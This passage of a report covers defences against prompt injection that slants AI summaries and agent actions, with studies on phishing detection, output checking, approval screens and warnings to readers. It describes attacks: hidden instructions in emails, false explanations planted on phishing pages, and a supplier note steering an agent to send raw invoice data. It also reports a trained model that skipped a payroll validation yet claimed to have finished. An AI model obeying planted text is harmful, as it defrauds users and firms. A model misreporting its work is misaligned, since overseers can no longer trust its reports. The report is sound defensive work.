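Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside text. This guards against commands, like the one in Gibney's hidden passage not to mention the original message, but not against false facts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes training as having the best reported balance of safety and usefulness among the types of defence it compares. However, the protection depends on the styles of attack used in training.

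Current models still fail against a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker, also Gemini 4 Argon, could query it 150 times, and only 66% at the largest number of queries tested. These conditions suit someone who can rehearse on a copy of the target assistant, but a person who sends one email and never sees the summary would have a harder time.

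Training can also make an assistant's reports less accurate when nobody is attacking. *RAISED* (2026) describes harmless tasks in which the model needs to follow guidance from a trusted tool. In one, the model has to finalize a payroll, and the tool's output requires validating the timesheets first. One of the trained models skipped the validation and claimed to have finished. A model trained with the paper's own method validated them first, so this side effect seems avoidable.

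### Phishing verdicts and outside evidence

InjectDefuser, which Koide and colleagues introduced in February 2026, protects a model that detects phishing websites. It is more promising against false claims because it can look up the genuine web addresses of the brand that the page appears to represent, and the attacker doesn't control that evidence. It also labels everything on the page as untrusted and tells the model to ignore instructions there. After the model answers, software checks that the answer has the required format.

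The researchers made 2,000 test pages by putting 25 planted messages in eight places on imitation login pages for ten brands. They made another 225 by altering real phishing pages, and checked how many of 250 legitimate websites the system wrongly flagged. Each cell of the table shows the rate with a simple prompt, followed by the rate with InjectDefuser.

| Model | Attack success, imitation pages | Attack success, real phishing pages | Legitimate sites flagged |
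|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

GPT-5 did less well on real pages than on the imitation pages, where its result was almost perfect. Gemma also became much more likely to flag any site, and wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate ones. All four models are now old, and Koide and colleagues tested only simple attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

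An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to call the page phishing, even if its answer was a refusal or unusable. That makes sense for an automated system, which breaks in either case. But for a person asking whether a site is safe, a refusal is much less dangerous than a false "yes", so these success rates may overstate how often someone would be misled.

The most effective messages were false explanations, such as a claim that the page belonged to a university's security training. With the simple prompt, these messages fooled GPT-5 in 58.3% of cases and Grok in 97.3%. Looking up the brand's real address can expose such a claim, but the table gives results for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the lookup contributed.

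### Checking the answer

Software that inspects answers can be very reliable when the target is precisely defined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and adapted when it failed. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

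A filter can find secrets because its developer knows what they are, but nobody has a list of every false statement an attacker might plant. A program could still check statements against facts on record, such as by comparing every account number in a summary with the firm's supplier records. This would catch the thief's number however convincing the email was. It would also flag every genuine change of bank, but someone ought to check those changes anyway.

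Most statements in a summary have no such record behind them, so the checker has to compare them with the source. It can split the summary into claims and look for support for each, as researchers did with Google's search summaries. The result depends on which version of the source the checker reads. In Gibney's August test, the false sum was in the extracted text but not in the displayed email, so a checker would have had to read the displayed email to detect it. When the forged message was in plain view, both versions supported the false sum, and the checker would have approved it. It would also approve a one-sided summary made of accurate claims.

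To find omissions, a checker has to list the important points in the source and look for each in the summary. This could catch a summary that reported the forged sum and left out the genuine one, even though both were visible. But it can't catch the omission of something the assistant never retrieved, such as the health agency's page about lacquer fumes.

Linking each statement to a source passage lets the user do some of this checking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that recommends products based on customer reviews. Links can help a shopper confirm that a product has a claimed advantage, but they may not show why the assistant passed over the alternatives, so the shopper could miss an attack that discredits a competitor. She might also have to count the links, because one claimed advantage could come from a single review and another from fifty.

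Comparing a summary with a second, independent one might reveal a problem even if nobody knows the right answer. *MetaPI* (2026) describes MELON, a related defence for agents, which reruns each step with the user's request removed. If the agent proposes a similar action both times, the outside text probably prompted it. MELON compares only actions, so it wouldn't detect a slanted summary. Chang and colleagues add that a planted instruction can go undetected in such a test if it takes effect only when the user makes a particular request.

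Comparing two summaries would help only if they didn't share the same mistake. Asking one model twice is little use, since all ten of Gibney's injected summaries gave the same false sum. Two different models might do better. Without safeguards, Pai's attacks fooled Claude Haiku 14.4% of the time and Gemini 21.1%. An attack would fool both about 3% of the time if their failures were independent (0.144 × 0.211), but 14.4% of the time if every attack that fooled Haiku also fooled Gemini. One model could also read a picture of the email while the other reads its extracted text. A disagreement could then expose hidden text, but both models would still read a forged message written in visible text.

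Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a design that stops one document from influencing how the model reads the others. To summarize reviews, a model reads each one separately and records only whether it mentions certain things, such as a good price or ease of use, and ordinary software adds up the results. With forty hotel reviews, an instruction planted in one could change any total by at most one, or 2.5 percentage points. If the model read all forty together, the same instruction could change the whole summary. The design doesn't stop someone from posting ten fake reviews, and it reports only on categories chosen in advance. If the categories were the pool, the breakfast and the location, the report would leave out complaints about bedbugs even without an attack.

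## What can help the person who reads the report?

Some slanted reports will get past every filter, and then only the reader can catch them. The bookkeeper would need a reason to doubt the summary, access to the email as a person sees it, a check quick enough to do on a busy morning, and the authority to hold the payment until she has an answer. These depend on each other, because a warning is little use if she can't settle her doubts, and she may not open a link to the source unless something prompts her to.

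Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a small example with no attacker. A participant was using a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have checked the cart in seconds and corrected the order, but had no reason to doubt the log.

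### Warning people in advance

A general warning can supply that reason, at least in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot had instructions to change each person's mind, usually by arguing against their initial view.

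Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the Grok experiment, a third group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the shift in people's opinions by an average of 48.1% per topic, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. The effect looks smaller in raw points. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning shifted by 8.42 points on average, and the warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, or roughly a quarter. That fraction is approximate because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

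In the Grok experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, and the fuller one, which also disclosed the chatbot's aim, reduced it by 3.50. Each result was close to the limit of what chance could produce. Disclosing the aim made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the general warning accounts for most of the reduction, that is good news for the bookkeeper, because nobody can tell her in advance what an unknown attacker wants her to believe.

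A warning would do harm if it also made people reject accurate information. Participants' general trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether people who read the warning would also discount an honest answer. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to later research.

They also tested conversations rather than summaries. Someone who argues with a chatbot for three or more exchanges can see that it keeps pressing one side, and the warning helps her understand what that means. But a summary that gives a false account number contains no argument to resist. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, and in HAT-Lab, people who saw an opening disclaimer still missed most of the tampering. A warning gives the reader a reason to doubt, but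 it doesn't provide the other things she needs.

### Putting the source beside the summary

Many assistants already link their statements to sources, but readers have to check those sources themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an experiment on chatbot answers, only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42.1%) checked any. The researchers had chosen some citations at random, and these had nothing to do with the answer. People who checked them trusted the answer no more than one with no citations. So checking can remove the credibility that a bad citation might lend.

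A reader can check a confidence rating without opening anything, but the rating is a poor safeguard if an attacker can influence it too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. People who saw a confidence rating gave correct answers an average of 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also gave answers with a high confidence rating 3.77 and those with a low rating 3.62, so the rating influenced them about as much as whether the answer was correct. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

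Showing the reader the evidence is more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a display that lets a reader hover over a claim about data to see the steps and results behind it. Participants appeared to rate wrong claims as less accurate with this display than with computer code or no explanation.

But seeing the evidence doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display that splits an AI answer into separate claims, marks those that the source papers don't support, and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text with this display and with ordinary citations. The new display lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, yet they kept about three quarters of the AI's wording either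 way. The display gave them reason to doubt the AI and access to the evidence, but checking still took too long. They had about twenty minutes per task, more than half of them mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote of having "depended on the AI more" because of it.

A better layout can make it easier to check a summary against its sources. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, gave 18 people a summary and 60 source documents, with supporting and contradicting passages already marked. When the documents appeared in a plain list, people got an average of 6.3 of ten tasks right in 12.3 minutes. When the documents were arranged on the screen by the part of the summary they related to, people got 8.6 right in 8.2 minutes. The layout helped most with working out which topics the documents covered and how many documents discussed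 a topic. A reader who can do that is more likely to notice when a summary of forty hotel reviews barely mentions bedbugs that many of the reviews describe. The layout hardly helped people find claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support.

Faster checking can also create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that shows what the user asked for and what the agent assumed. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the older display.

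A useful display for the bookkeeper might show the account number from the summary beside the one in her firm's records, and quote the supplier's footer asking customers to phone. The quotations would have to come from the email as a person sees it. This is a proposal, and the experiments above used ordinary errors, so they don't show how well such displays would work against someone trying to defeat them.

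### Approval screens that state the consequence

A reader also needs to be able to stop an action before it happens. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of when agents should ask for confirmation, reports that agents usually finish the task and show the user only the result. Other systems ask for approval before an important step, but describe that step on its own.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and filename both look right. The paper's approval screen repeats the user's original restriction and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Separate software records what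 the agent did without relying on the agent's own account, so an attacker can't change the screen just by corrupting that account.

They tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
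| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the true effect could range from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens.

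Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than in this test. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and people approve them at the rates in the table. With the consequence screen instead of the short description, people would stop about three more harmful requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The difference in legitimate approvals could be partly due to chance, and people who rarely see a harmful request might stop reading the screen. Still, a screen like this makes the most sense for a few serious actions.

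The statements on the screen were always correct in this study. In a separate test, the recording software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A confident but wrong statement could mislead the person it was meant to help, and Hossain and colleagues call for a test of whether reviewers would catch one. The design also wouldn't protect the bookkeeper, because her assistant never asks her to approve the payment.

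### Rules that don't depend on suspicion

A firm can protect her even if she suspects nothing. It could require staff to confirm every change of bank details by phone, using a number already in the firm's records. Unlike the request in the supplier's footer, this rule would still apply if it were missing from a summary. It should also require a named colleague to record the call, since according to the false summary, the firm had already confirmed the change.

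The rule meets all four needs. The bookkeeper doesn't need a reason to doubt any particular email, the supplier is an independent source, the call takes a few minutes, and she has the authority to hold the payment even if it is described as urgent in the summary. The rule could still fail if the thief had altered the firm's records or could answer the supplier's phone. The case for it is based on this reasoning rather than on experiments with slanted reports.

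When a decision has no single fact to confirm, such as whether to sign a contract or reject a job candidate, the person deciding can read the original document, preferably before the summary. In the shopping experiment, an unfavorable summary swayed people less than half as much when they had read the reviews first. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites earlier research in which people overrelied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't make them do this, so a firm may have to require its staff to decide first.

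A firm can also audit a random sample of reports by comparing each with its source. If a share s of all reports are slanted and the auditor checks n of them, then

P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 1% of reports are slanted, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking about 300 gives a 95% chance. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every slanted report she checks. If she recognizes only half, the chance with 100 reports falls to 39%. The firm also has to keep both the summaries and the originals so that she can compare them.

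An audit like this works well for problems that affect many reports, such as a planted memory that keeps slanting them toward one supplier. It is much worse at catching a single targeted message. If the thief's email produced the only slanted summary among 10,000, a random check of 100 would have a 1% chance of including it, and the check might come too late to stop the payment. If 200 of the summaries concerned payment details, checking 100 of those would raise the chance to 50%, and checking all 200 before anyone pays would be better.

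### Does checking use up the time saved?

A user can keep most of the time an assistant saves by checking only the summaries where the stakes are high. Suppose the bookkeeper receives 60 emails a day and each summary saves her two minutes of reading, or two hours in total. Reading every original would use up those two hours. But if only three emails concern payments, and she spends two minutes reading and five minutes phoning for each, the checks take 21 minutes and she still saves 99. People already do something like this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked answers sometimes but not always, and 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to check.

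It is hard to decide which reports are high-stakes. If the bookkeeper relies on the summary to decide, the thief can make it describe a change of bank details as routine. It is safer to tie the check to the action, so that any payment to a new account requires a call regardless of the summary. This works less well for opinions that form gradually, because someone who reads slightly slanted answers about a supplier for a year may never do anything that triggers a check.

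### Who is responsible when an outsider corrupts a report?

The thief is responsible for the fraud, but it is less clear whether the assistant's maker, the business that operates it, or the furniture firm shares the blame. The European Union's AI Act only partly answers this. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, this includes sufficiently serious harm to financial interests. A large stolen payment might qualify, but buying a slightly worse camera probably wouldn't.

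The ban covers selling, deploying or using such a system, so it is a better fit for an operator that instructs its own assistant to deceive customers than for a thief who corrupts someone else's assistant. Recital 29 also cautions against presuming that a company intended to distort behavior when the cause was outside its control and it couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Researchers have warned about indirect prompt injection since 2023, so a company might struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

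The Act's human oversight rules come closer to what a reader needs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit assessment, so they could protect an employer whose assistant ranks doctored CVs, but they wouldn't normally cover an email summarizer. They also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

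Who bears the furniture firm's loss would depend on other laws and on its contracts, because neither provision settles it. Responsibility inside the firm may be just as unclear. Dykstra points out that a colleague who signs off on something can be questioned and disciplined, but nobody is responsible for an AI agent's approval unless the organization has assigned someone that responsibility. The firm can assign it by naming the person who must confirm a change of bank details and giving her the power to refuse it.
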